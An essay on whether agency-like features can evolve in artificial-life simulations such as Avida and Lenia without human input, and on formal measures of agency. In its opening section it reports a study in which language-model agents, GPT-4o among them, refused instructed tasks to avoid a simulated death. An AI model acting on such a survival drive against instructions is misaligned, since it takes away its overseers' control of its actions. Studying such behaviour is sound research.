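# Can agency evolve in artificial populations without human-derived concepts?

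## What does it mean to ask whether agency can evolve without human concepts?

Artificial evolution means evolving populations inside a computer. The individuals may be short programs, simulated cells or small neural networks. They reproduce, their offspring vary slightly, and some leave more offspring than others. The work belongs to artificial life, a field with roots in the early 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann searched for a pattern on a grid that could copy itself.

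Researchers sometimes report that an artificial population has come to sense its surroundings, remember, pursue goals or keep itself intact, all features people associate with agents. If selection alone produced these features, the result is evidence about evolution in general, because it adds a second case to the one on Earth. If the people who built the simulation supplied them, perhaps without noticing, the result is better evidence of how those people think about agents than of how evolution works.

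### Two systems that avoid harm

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in control of characters on a grid. A language model is a program that learns to predict human writing. In one test the instructions told the model to go north and fetch a treasure, and warned that the way led through a poison zone where it would soon die. Nothing in the instructions asked it to stay alive. On a safe route GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, complied in every trial. With poison in the way it complied in a third of them, and often stopped at the edge of the zone or turned back. Two other models fell just as far, from 100% to 33%, while three walked into the poison every time. (All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only a handful of trials per model.)

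The other system contains no language. In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) simulated a world in which a kind of matter flows across a grid and gathers into compact moving blobs. To find a blob that could cross a field of obstacles, they generated variants of the world's rules and starting pattern, sixteen at a time, scored each on the distance its blob covered, and shifted the next batch towards the high scorers. The resulting blob resists deformation when it hits walls and finds its way out the far side. Matter cannot vanish in this world, so a collision threatens the blob's shape and progress more than its existence, but the behaviour looks much like the language model's caution.

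Masumori and Ikegami attribute the language models' caution to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival that a model picks up as it learns to predict the text. They did not test this explanation, but while it remains possible, the experiment cannot show what selection does on its own. Natural selection may well be behind the caution, but it would be the selection that shaped the humans who wrote the text. The blob was not trained on human writing, so whatever it does must come from the rules, the score and the process of selection. That makes it a candidate for agency that evolved without human concepts, but only a candidate, because Plantec and colleagues chose to reward crossing obstacles.

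### How evolution runs in a computer

Avida, a platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, is a clear example of an evolving artificial population. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) describes how it works. The *population* consists of small programs, each a sequence of instructions that serves as its genome. A program reproduces by copying its genome, instruction by instruction, into a fresh region of memory, which provides *inheritance*. Copying errors sometimes replace an instruction with a random one, which provides *variation*. Memory and processor time are limited, so programs that copy themselves faster crowd out slower ones, which is *selection*. Biologists consider three conditions jointly sufficient for evolution by natural selection: replication, heritable variation, and differences in reproductive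 success caused by that variation. Avida meets all three without imitating any particular organism.

Selection can happen in two ways. In most evolutionary computing, the experimenter writes a *fitness function*, a formula that scores each individual, and the scores determine which ones reproduce. Plantec and colleagues' obstacle course worked this way. *Endogenous selection* happens without a score, when some individuals last longer or copy themselves more because of how their world works.

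Flow-Lenia can run in this mode too. In another set of simulations, Plantec and colleagues attached some of the rule settings to the matter itself, so that a blob carries its own settings as an organism carries genes. When matter from two blobs flows into the same cell, one blob's settings take over the cell, with better odds for the blob that brings more matter. Random disturbances alter the settings in small patches. Settings that hold on to matter and convert their neighbours' matter spread across the grid without anyone ranking the blobs. Over 500,000 steps, the surviving settings formed branching lineages. The number of distinct settings grew less than in proportion to the mutation rate, which Plantec and colleagues took as a sign of competition. But a finite grid on which settings replaced one another purely by luck would probably give a similar curve, so this result is better evidence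 of crowding than of selection.

Underneath any of this lies the *substrate*: the rules, instruction set or physics of the simulated world, which somebody fixes before evolution starts. In Avida it is a programming language. In many other experiments it is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells in which every cell updates by the same rule from the states of its neighbours. In symbols,

$$a_x^{t+1} = f(\mathcal{N}(a_x^t)),$$

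where $a_x^t$ is the state of the cell at position $x$ at time $t$, $\mathcal{N}$ picks out that cell and its neighbours, and $f$ is the shared rule. The best-known example is the Game of Life, where cells are either on or off and small patterns known as gliders travel across the grid. Lenia, the parent of Flow-Lenia, lets cells take any value between 0 and 1. Each cell computes a weighted average of its surroundings, a growth function $G$ turns the average into a push up or down, and the cell moves a small step in that direction:

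$$A^{t+dt} = [A^t + dt \, G(K * A^t)]_0^1.$$

Here $A$ is the whole grid, $K$ holds the weights, $*$ applies them around every cell, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and 1. No term in the equation stands for a body, a sensor or an obstacle. Any pattern that holds together and moves does so because of many local updates.

### Agency, intelligence and consciousness

An *agency-like property* is a measurable feature that people associate with agents, such as goal-directed action, self-maintenance, memory or a model of the world. It differs from intelligence in the ordinary sense, which is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, and a system can have either without the other. Plantec and colleagues evolved a blob that looks goal-directed because it follows a chemical gradient to its source, but it can do very little else. In *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, Vimal, Mathis and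 colleagues (2025) started with a mixture of simple functions and obtained small functions that add numbers correctly. These are competent at arithmetic, but they have no goals and do nothing to preserve themselves.

Consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, is even further removed. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suspect that people often conflate agency with consciousness and sentience. They use a minimal notion of agency, in which an agent is a unit that maintains itself, can evolve, and resists thermal equilibrium. They add that this falls well short of a theory of human agency.

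Some authors do want to go further. The web essay *The Uncontaminated Test* proposes measuring the structure of emotional states in systems that have never met human language, and argues that a positive result would shift the burden of proof onto anyone who denied that those systems have experiences. Its argument relies on a prior thesis, that experience simply is structure of the right sort. A reader who rejects the thesis can accept every measurement and remain unmoved. So evidence that a pattern avoids walls is evidence for one agency-like property. It doesn't show that the pattern could solve a new problem, and it certainly doesn't show that hitting the wall hurts. (Deciding when a pattern deserves even the modest description is a hard problem in its own right.)

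### Six places where human concepts can enter

*Contamination* here means any route by which human concepts, rather than selection inside the system, account for a behaviour or for its description as agency. The six routes are data, substrate, selection, search, measurement and interpretation.

The most obvious way for human concepts to enter an experiment is through data. A language model's pretrained weights, the numbers it learns from human text, already contain human ways of thinking. A population of agents evolved on top of those weights would start with a large repertoire of human behaviour.

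Human concepts in the substrate are easier to overlook. O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues (2014), in *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*, used Avida to study how prey evolve defences against predators. Their ancestral programs only moved about blindly and attempted to feed and reproduce. Descendants with a long history of predation evolved to turn more often and drew fewer attacks. But the version of Avida they used offers programs 60 instructions, including one that copies the whole genome and produces an offspring, one that looks ahead and one that attacks prey. In 30 populations the researchers allowed the attack instruction to appear by mutation. In another 30 they blocked it, so those populations evolved without predators. Evolution shaped when programs attacked and when they turned, but attacking itself was predefined as a single instruction.

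In systems that use selection, human concepts enter through the criteria for reproduction. Avida can give programs extra processor time for performing logic operations such as NOT or NAND, which lets them copy themselves faster. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers define which tasks are available and what happens when a program succeeds. If the population then evolves to perform logic, it does so because researchers chose to reward logic.

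Doing without a fitness function doesn't necessarily close this route. Vimal and colleagues describe their selection as endogenous, and in a sense it is. Their world is a soup of small functions that collide at random, each taking another as its input and producing a new function. Into the soup they drop a special function with a test inside it, for instance whether a candidate, given 2 and 3, returns 5:

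$$\mathit{atf} = \lambda f.\ (\mathit{test}\ f)\ f\ \mathit{atf}$$

This tester takes a candidate $f$ and returns $f$ if it passes the test, or the tester itself if it doesn't. A version that returns a hundred copies of $f$ was enough to keep a rare addition function from getting lost. No outside program scores anything, and the laws of the soup stay the same throughout, but the concept of addition still came from the researchers. The soup also produced what they call trickster functions, which pass the test but can't add, so selection favored whatever passed the test, whether or not it could add.

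Selection determines which individuals reproduce within a world, but a separate search determines which worlds people keep and write about. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) note in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* that until recently, people found most self-maintaining patterns by eye, after long manual exploration. Only 30 of the 117,000 random Lenia settings they tried produced a pattern that held together and moved. A gallery of lifelike Lenia creatures therefore shows only the few patterns that someone kept because they looked alive.

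Instead of searching by eye, Hamon and colleagues used an algorithm that sets increasingly distant targets and adjusts the rules until a pattern reaches them through obstacles. It did far better than chance, producing 486 moving patterns from 1,600 stored settings. The researchers still chose the kind of target, the penalty for missing it and the "empirical agency filter" that determines what counts as a success. The patterns also did not evolve, because the algorithm adjusts the rules by gradient descent, which changes them directly to lower the penalty. Other researchers let a foundation model choose, but this is a large model trained on human text or images, so human data still influences the choice.

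A measurement can include a theory about what minds are like. *The Uncontaminated Test* defines valence, roughly how good or bad things are for a pattern, as the change in the pattern's distance from the point at which it falls apart. This is reasonable to compute, but the formula gives a number for any pattern that can fall apart, whether or not it has anything resembling a feeling. A human author chose to name that number after a dimension of emotion.

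Human concepts can enter last through interpretation, in the words people use and the runs they choose to show. The same essay proposes to translate the signals of evolved agents by having a vision-language model, trained to describe pictures in human terms, label the scenes in which the signals occur. If an agent signals while in a corner with a threat approaching, the model labels the scene as fear, and the signal is taken to mean fear. The essay calls this uncontaminated because the agent never learned the concept. The agent didn't, but every meaning assigned to its signals is still a human concept. On the choice of runs, Plantec and colleagues note that some of their simulations are "visually appealing to us" while others are chaotic and hard for people to read. A paper that showed only the appealing ones would make agency look much more common than it is.

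### What "zero contamination" could mean

*The Uncontaminated Test* reports experiments on evolving Lenia patterns and describes them as systems with "zero human contamination". The phrase can be read as a weak or a strong requirement. The weak requirement is that no human data enter the system, including text, images, recordings of behaviour and pretrained weights. The strong requirement is that no human concept enter by any of the six routes. Plantec and colleagues' obstacle-crossing blob and Avida's prey meet the weak requirement but fall far short of the strong one. A system whose author has picked six dimensions of emotion to look for also fails the strong requirement.

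The platform in *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) is a serious attempt to remove the most conspicuous human contribution, the fitness function. Evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs after the function was completely removed (95% confidence interval about 30% to 83%). Much of the human design remained, though. Survival still depends on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, three criteria the designer chose. A regulator adjusts the harshness of the world to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable, and an archive reintroduces old genomes when novelty runs low. Removing either one raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%, so continued evolution depended heavily on both. The companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), describes the rest of the world: a standard set of chemical equations, sensors that read the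 nearest cells, and a choice of exactly three actions (move, secrete, idle).

More of the human input could be removed, but not all of it, because somebody has to write the simulation. Early enthusiasts of artificial life recognized this. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reproduces a statement of theirs that artificial organisms will "originally be designed by humans". Even if the rules are drawn at random, a person must choose the range to draw from. After the run, a person must also decide what to look for in a record that may contain millions of grid states.

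Hamidi and Deacon argue on theoretical grounds that an artificial agent whose reward comes from an engineer has norms that are "borrowed, not generated". Giving it curiosity instead just swaps one human objective for another. Evolution doesn't end the regress either, because it presupposes things that already replicate and maintain themselves, and those are part of what a theory of agency should explain. They think the regress stops only at a unit that physically produces and maintains itself, though anyone simulating such a unit would still have to write the physics.

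A fair objection to the strong demand is that not every human concept does damage. The rule of the Game of Life uses the human ideas of a neighbour and of counting to three, but neither contains anything about fleeing or remembering. If a pattern in that world came to flee, the rule would not have specified that behaviour. On this view, only concepts of the particular behaviour matter, and a simple, general substrate can come very close to keeping them out. This seems right about the rule itself, but it doesn't explain why people study that rule. A rule of the same form must say what happens to a live or a dead cell for each count of live neighbours from 0 to 8, which makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 262,144 possible rules. People study the Game of Life and ignore nearly all the others because its patterns are interesting to watch.

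The strong demand is therefore best treated as a limit that no experiment will reach if a person builds and interprets it. Experiments can still differ greatly in how close they come, and we can identify how each one falls short.

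## How can agency be recognised without the observer reading it in?

Ascribing a goal to a system can predict its behaviour without showing that it has agency. For example, a ball released at the rim of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and settles at the bottom. An observer who says that the ball wants to reach the bottom will correctly predict where it ends up. If that were enough for agency, every pattern that drifts towards anything would have it, and an experiment on artificial evolution could hardly fail to find agency.

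The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought such talk could be legitimate and tried to specify when. We can predict a thing's behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics, which he called taking the *physical stance*, or we can take the *intentional stance*, treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Roughly, he held that the intentional stance is appropriate when it helps us predict. It doesn't help much with the ball, because "it wants the bottom" predicts the resting place but not the overshoot, whereas physics predicts both. It also leads to mistakes. If there were a low ridge across the slope, we would expect a ball that wanted the bottom to go around it, but the ball may stop behind it.

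Other systems are easier to describe with the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) mentions the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays well even when it only reacts to the board, without searching future moves. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. The thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the intentional one, "keep the room near the set temperature".

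How useful a description is depends on who is using it, which is a difficulty for experiments on evolution. An observer who could compute every cell of a Lenia world as quickly as we guess at motives would not need the intentional stance, even though the patterns would be the same. People also guess at motives very readily. If we rely on what feels natural to say and conclude that a pattern is avoiding a wall, we introduce human concepts through interpretation, even if the simulation contained none.

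### Criteria that go beyond a useful description

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have *individuality*, a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Its interactions must have an *asymmetry*, meaning that it is a source of its own action and isn't only acted upon. It must also have *normativity*, meaning goals or norms that regulate how it deals with its environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition with one change. It separates having a norm from adjusting behaviour in light of it, and calls the second *adaptivity*.

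The ball has a boundary, but gravity and the bowl account for all of its motion, and nothing that happens to it counts as failure by any standard of its own. The criteria therefore correctly exclude it as an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) notes that such definitions are not particularly controversial. Its working definition adds perception as a requirement and accepts any goal, which makes it very weak.

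The criteria are hard to apply to a grid of numbers. Hamon and colleagues define individuality as a structure's ability to preserve a unity in space and time, and self-maintenance as its ability to change its interactions with its surroundings so as to stay intact. But Lenia has no membranes to mark a pattern's boundary, and an obstacle affects a pattern only by deforming it, which they compare to touch. Their algorithm scores a run by the final position of the pattern's centre of mass. This is easy to compute, but two fragments on either side of a point can have the same centre of mass as a single body at that point, so the position alone doesn't show whether an individual is there.

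Normativity is even harder to recognise, because nobody can see a norm. Hamidi and Deacon propose that the terminal goal of a biological agent is to persist long enough to replicate, and that goals such as finding food or keeping a steady temperature serve that one. This is attractive for simulations because an experimenter doesn't need to write a score for persistence. But persistence alone can't be sufficient for agency, since a rock persists for a very long time without acting to preserve itself. The formal measures below are different attempts to define what acting to preserve oneself means.

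### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They observe a system that receives inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y$, and they compare two families of explanation. A *device* explanation $d$ is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* explanation names a goal $u$ and predicts the outputs of something that pursues $u$ with occasional mistakes. If both families start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the system is an agent:

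$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{device} \mid x, y)} = \frac{\sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)}{\sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a system pursuing goal $u$ would produce the observed outputs, and $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that mechanical rule $d$ would produce them. The weights $w$ reflect how plausible each goal or rule was before the outputs were observed.

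One experiment compared device and agent explanations for the movements of a triangle in a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device rules chose the next move from the last move and the kind of cell straight ahead, which allows more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. Each agent had one of just four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanations by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanations by about 900 to one. They still strongly favoured the agent explanations when the triangle took an inefficient route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough.

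In one further trajectory, the observer's assumption about goals determined whether the triangle was classed as an agent or a device. The triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to another. Orseau and colleagues first assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, and their figures then imply odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When they allowed the goal to change along the way, the odds for the same path became roughly 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. Allowing changes of goal is reasonable, because people do change their minds, but the observer has to decide to allow them.

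The list of permitted goals is another human choice. A creature heading for an empty corner would fit none of the four balloons and would probably look like a device. To avoid this choice, Orseau and colleagues consider admitting every computable goal and every computable rule, giving more weight to those with short programs. But any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a general-purpose planning program of fixed length, so the odds in favour of agency can't rise above a fixed limit, however long one watches. Penalising device rules for their computing time weakens this effect, but nearly everything may then look like an agent, because agents' planning time isn't penalised. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. This is sensible, but an observer who chose a different penalty would draw the line between agents and devices somewhere else.

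MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but their measure is a matter of degree. They ask how much better we predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal than if we assume that it chooses at random. For a single choice $D$ among $n$ options, made after observing $S$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

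MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour of a hypothetical agent pursuing the goal $U$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. Trying every $\beta$ allows unreliable agents to score as goal-directed too. $\pi_\beta$ is otherwise as random as possible, so it includes no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of competence.

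MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ does too, and achieves an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random achieves −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Their measure is zero whenever the system has no causal influence on the goal.

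When the goal is unknown, the researcher supplies a class of candidate goals, and the score is the highest that any goal in the class achieves. Adding goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it. The form of the goals may be a more serious problem for evolved creatures. Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological goals are often limits to stay within, such as keeping risk below a lethal level while gathering food, and that they cannot be represented as a single quantity to maximise. The best policy under such a limit may be random, such as foraging half the time. If the only options are to forage or stay put, an animal that follows this policy scores zero on MEG, the same as an animal with no goals.

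### Changing the consequences

Observed behaviour can also fit a goal by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Because the rock is so effective at reducing the flow of water, a measure that considers only what a system actually does, like the one in *Agents and Devices*, may wrongly classify it as an agent. But the rock would not adapt if somebody widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its choices began to have different effects.

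Their worked case is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to find this out. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. In symbols, the test asks whether

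$$P(\tilde D \mid do(\tilde X = a)) \neq P(\tilde D \mid do(\tilde X = b)),$$

where $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde X$ is the rule that turns its choice into a position, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets the value while holding the other rules fixed.

As a control, the experimenter disconnects the choice from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses, and then moves the cheese. If the mouse still changes its rule, it wasn't doing so to get the cheese. Similar disconnections distinguish ends from means. If the mouse ignores the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

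I think this is a better test than fitting goals to a recording, because it can rule out the lucky rock, but it is also more demanding. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right agents, assuming that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can set each rule however they like. The proof doesn't cover an evolved creature that merely does well enough. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody must label by hand which variables are events and which are the rules behind events. This is awkward in a cellular automaton, since one update rule governs both the creature and its world, and changing how the world responds usually changes the creature too. Hamon and colleagues' version of Lenia is a partial exception, because its obstacles have a separate, hand-built rule that an experimenter could alter without changing the pattern's own rule.

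Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Suppose a creature seeks food because food keeps it alive. If the researcher leaves survival out of the model, the procedure will label food as the creature's ultimate goal. If the researcher leaves out the actual decision variable, the procedure will label that variable's effects as decisions.

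A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes. Similarly, when a neural network has stopped learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished network.

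This test is useful for evolved populations. A simulated creature with a fixed response may fail it alone but pass when considered together with selection, because its descendants would respond differently in a changed world. What did the adapting then depends on the source of selection. With endogenous selection, the creation process is copying and dying inside the simulation. If a fitness function decides who reproduces, the creation process includes a criterion that a person wrote, and the goal-directedness may come from that criterion.

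### Information that matters for survival

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) replaces the experimenter's list of goals with a single goal, continued existence. Many things carry information about their surroundings, in that their states correlate with those of the surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this information *semantic* if the system needs it to keep existing. They test this by scrambling the correlation and checking whether the system becomes less able to keep existing.

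The researcher first divides the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$, and picks a *viability function* $V$ that measures how well the system still exists at a later time $\tau$. At the start, system and environment have some joint distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$. The scrambled version keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random:

$$\hat p(x_0, y_0) = p(x_0)\,p(y_0), \qquad \Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p_{X_\tau}).$$

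$\Delta V$ is the *value of information*, the viability the system loses when its correlations with the environment disappear. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble faster, so they lose no viability. Birds that remember where they hid food would lose a lot if someone moved them to a random forest. The *amount* of semantic information is the smallest number of bits of information about its environment that the system could keep without losing any viability.

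Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a food-seeker in a world of five locations. It starts in the middle with exact information about the food's location, which amounts to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Because it can eat food within one step of itself, distinguishing between the three middle locations doesn't help it survive. Removing that distinction reduces the information to 1.37 bits without changing its survival, so only about 60% of the original information contributes to survival.

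Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose treating autonomous agency as a matter of degree, so that a system is more of an agent the more semantic information it has. Their measure comes closer than any other here to self-maintenance in the biological sense, but it still involves several human choices. They acknowledge that the scientist supplies the viability function, though they hope it could eventually be derived from the system's own dynamics. The scientist also draws the line between system and environment, which their framework holds constant during the run. This is a problem for a Lenia blob, which soon drifts out of any fixed set of cells, and a bigger one for anything that grows or divides. The scientist must also choose a timescale, and for human beings they suggest somewhere between 100 milliseconds, our fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

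The starting distribution also affects how much semantic information is measured, though less obviously. Kolchinsky and Wolpert report that a hurricane has little semantic information, because it would last just as well if moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air. This result depends on their having considered only warm oceans. If the distribution had also included deserts, where hurricanes don't occur, scrambling would put some hurricanes over sand, where they would dissipate, and that loss would count as information that hurricanes have about the sea.

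One proposal for recognising agency more objectively is to choose the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that maximise semantic information. The researcher then doesn't have to choose them, but the method selects whichever description makes the system look most like an agent. A search through enough boundaries and timescales might find a fairly high score even in noise, so the result would mean little unless the same search were run, for comparison, on a system with no history of selection.

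### An invented forager

A small invented example helps to compare the measures. A forager lives in a world with two patches, only one of which has food, and the food is equally likely to be in either. The forager carries one bit of information about which patch has the food and goes to the patch the bit indicates. It survives the season with probability 0.9 if it reaches the food and 0.1 if it goes to the empty patch.

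With its information intact, the forager always finds the food and survives with probability 0.9. With the bit scrambled, it picks the right patch half the time, so it survives with probability $\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.5$. If the viability function is survival probability, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow, the value of information is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. The amount of semantic information is one bit, because there are only two patches and merging them destroys all the forager's information about where the food is. If the forager also carried a thousand bits about the colour of the sky, the amount of semantic information would still be one bit, and less than 0.1% of its information would affect its survival.

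Now take two relatives of this forager. One ignores the bit and chooses at random. The other has a harmful mutation and always goes to the patch *without* food. To compare them, it helps to add one more measure, *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced. It is the greatest amount of information that a system could send to its own later sensory state $S'$ through its choice of action $A$:

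$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Roughly, it measures how much control the system has over what it will experience, whether or not the system uses that control. The researcher decides what counts as an action and a sensor, and how many steps ahead to look. Each of the three foragers can reach either patch and, we assume, can tell which one it is in.

| | Seeks food | Chooses at random | Flees food |
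|---|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value of information | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| MacDermott and colleagues' MEG, with food as the goal | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of information separates all three foragers because it depends on survival. MEG can also detect directedness that doesn't help an organism survive. If food had no effect on survival, the food-seeker's information would be worthless by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, but the food-seeker's MEG would still be 0.69. A moth circling a lamp might be a real case of strong directedness towards something that does the organism no good. Empowerment is the same for all three foragers, so it is probably better to think of it as measuring an opportunity for agency than agency itself.

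The comparison of agents with devices is of little help here because "it goes where the bit points" and "it wants food" are both very short descriptions. Kenton and colleagues object generally that a single two-way choice leaves nothing to compress. Their own test depends on what happens when the bit starts pointing to the empty patch, which the example doesn't specify. A forager with a fixed rule follows the bit and usually starves, so by their definition it isn't an agent. If its descendants evolve to do the opposite of what the bit indicates, the lineage together with selection is an agent. The 0.4 would be the same in either case.

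### Does agency depend on the frame?

Every measure so far has left some choices to a person, and Abel and colleagues argue that better mathematics won't remove those choices. They hold that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, which consists of four commitments: where the system ends, which variables can count as causes, what separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

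"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" examines the conditions for agency in turn. For boundaries, it uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. For the source of action, it relies on Kenton and colleagues' acknowledgement that the choice of variables affects where an agent appears. Goals are the hardest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't rule out such goals, because a goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with anything a system does. Excluding them requires a further criterion, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Finally, a fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive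 if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and they give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. I think they are right that every measurement of agency depends on a frame, but it is less clear how much this should worry people who run experiments.

Even if agency is frame-dependent, one can argue that agreement across many frames is evidence for it. In two of their four claims, those about causes and adaptation, Abel and colleagues assert only that at least two frames give different answers. Nearly all sensible frames could still give the same answer. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and mention predictive power as a candidate. If some frames are better than others,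 it matters how many of the good ones agree.

The invented forager shows how this could work. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's preferred viability function is the negative of the system's entropy, so a system counts as viable when its state is predictable. Suppose someone applies this function carelessly, with only two states, alive and dead. Information is then worth about 0.53 bits to both the forager that seeks food and the one that flees it, because being reliably dead is as predictable as being reliably alive. Now suppose death is messy, with about a thousand equally likely arrangements of the remains (ten bits of entropy). The information is then worth 4.5 bits to the food-seeker and −3.5 bits to the fleeing forager. The food-seeker gets a positive value in every frame, including the one based on survival probability. The fleeing forager gets a positive value only in the two-state frame, and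 this disagreement makes it possible to find that frame's fault, which is that it treats death as a single state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make the same correction for messy states in their own model.

The reply has limits. The food-seeker's value also falls to zero if the timescale is so short that no forager has had time to starve, or so long that all of them have died of other causes. More importantly, agreement between frames is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Three viability functions do not provide independent evidence if they were all written by one person who already thinks of the forager as an animal that needs food. Even frames from different people may agree only because human observers share many intuitions about animals. Fixing the frames before seeing the results helps, as does applying the same frames to systems that never underwent selection, since a shared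 bias should then affect both sides of the comparison.

Even with complete agreement, we wouldn't know where the behaviour came from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore a system's history so that their measure can apply to things that never evolved, and a forager written by a programmer would get the same 0.4. Orseau and colleagues could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves in the balloon maze. If a person steered it to the magenta balloon, their method would still give odds of 900 to one that it is an agent.

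## How much of the result does the designer supply with the rules and rewards?

To find out where a behaviour came from, we have to examine the world it evolved in. Avida's world is unusually easy to examine because its researchers published the instructions and rewards they used, and a group of hostile critics has examined both.

### How a program earns processor time

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, asked whether Avida programs that could only copy themselves would evolve to perform logic functions. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a list of 26, and it runs on its own simulated processor. A program receives processor time, measured in instructions executed, in proportion to its length multiplied by its *merit*, which rises when the program performs a logic function.

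The functions operate on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic by itself. It returns 0 wherever both input strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else, so 1100 and 1010 give 0111. Programs have to build every other function from nands and instructions that fetch, store and output strings. EQU, short for "equals", returns 1 wherever the two strings agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. It takes at least five nands, more than any other function of one or two inputs.

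When a program outputs a string that matches the correct answer for a function at all 32 positions, Avida multiplies the program's merit by $2^n$, where $n$ is the smallest number of nands that can perform the function. The factor is 2 for NAND and 32 for EQU, and a program is rewarded only once in its life for each function. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions. Because the factors multiply, a program that performs all nine gets $2^{25}$, or over 33 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none.

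Every population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that a person had written. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give this ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions. The populations then evolved for about 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's copying speed.

### Evolution with and without stepping stones

Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned processor time and kept everything else the same.

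| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

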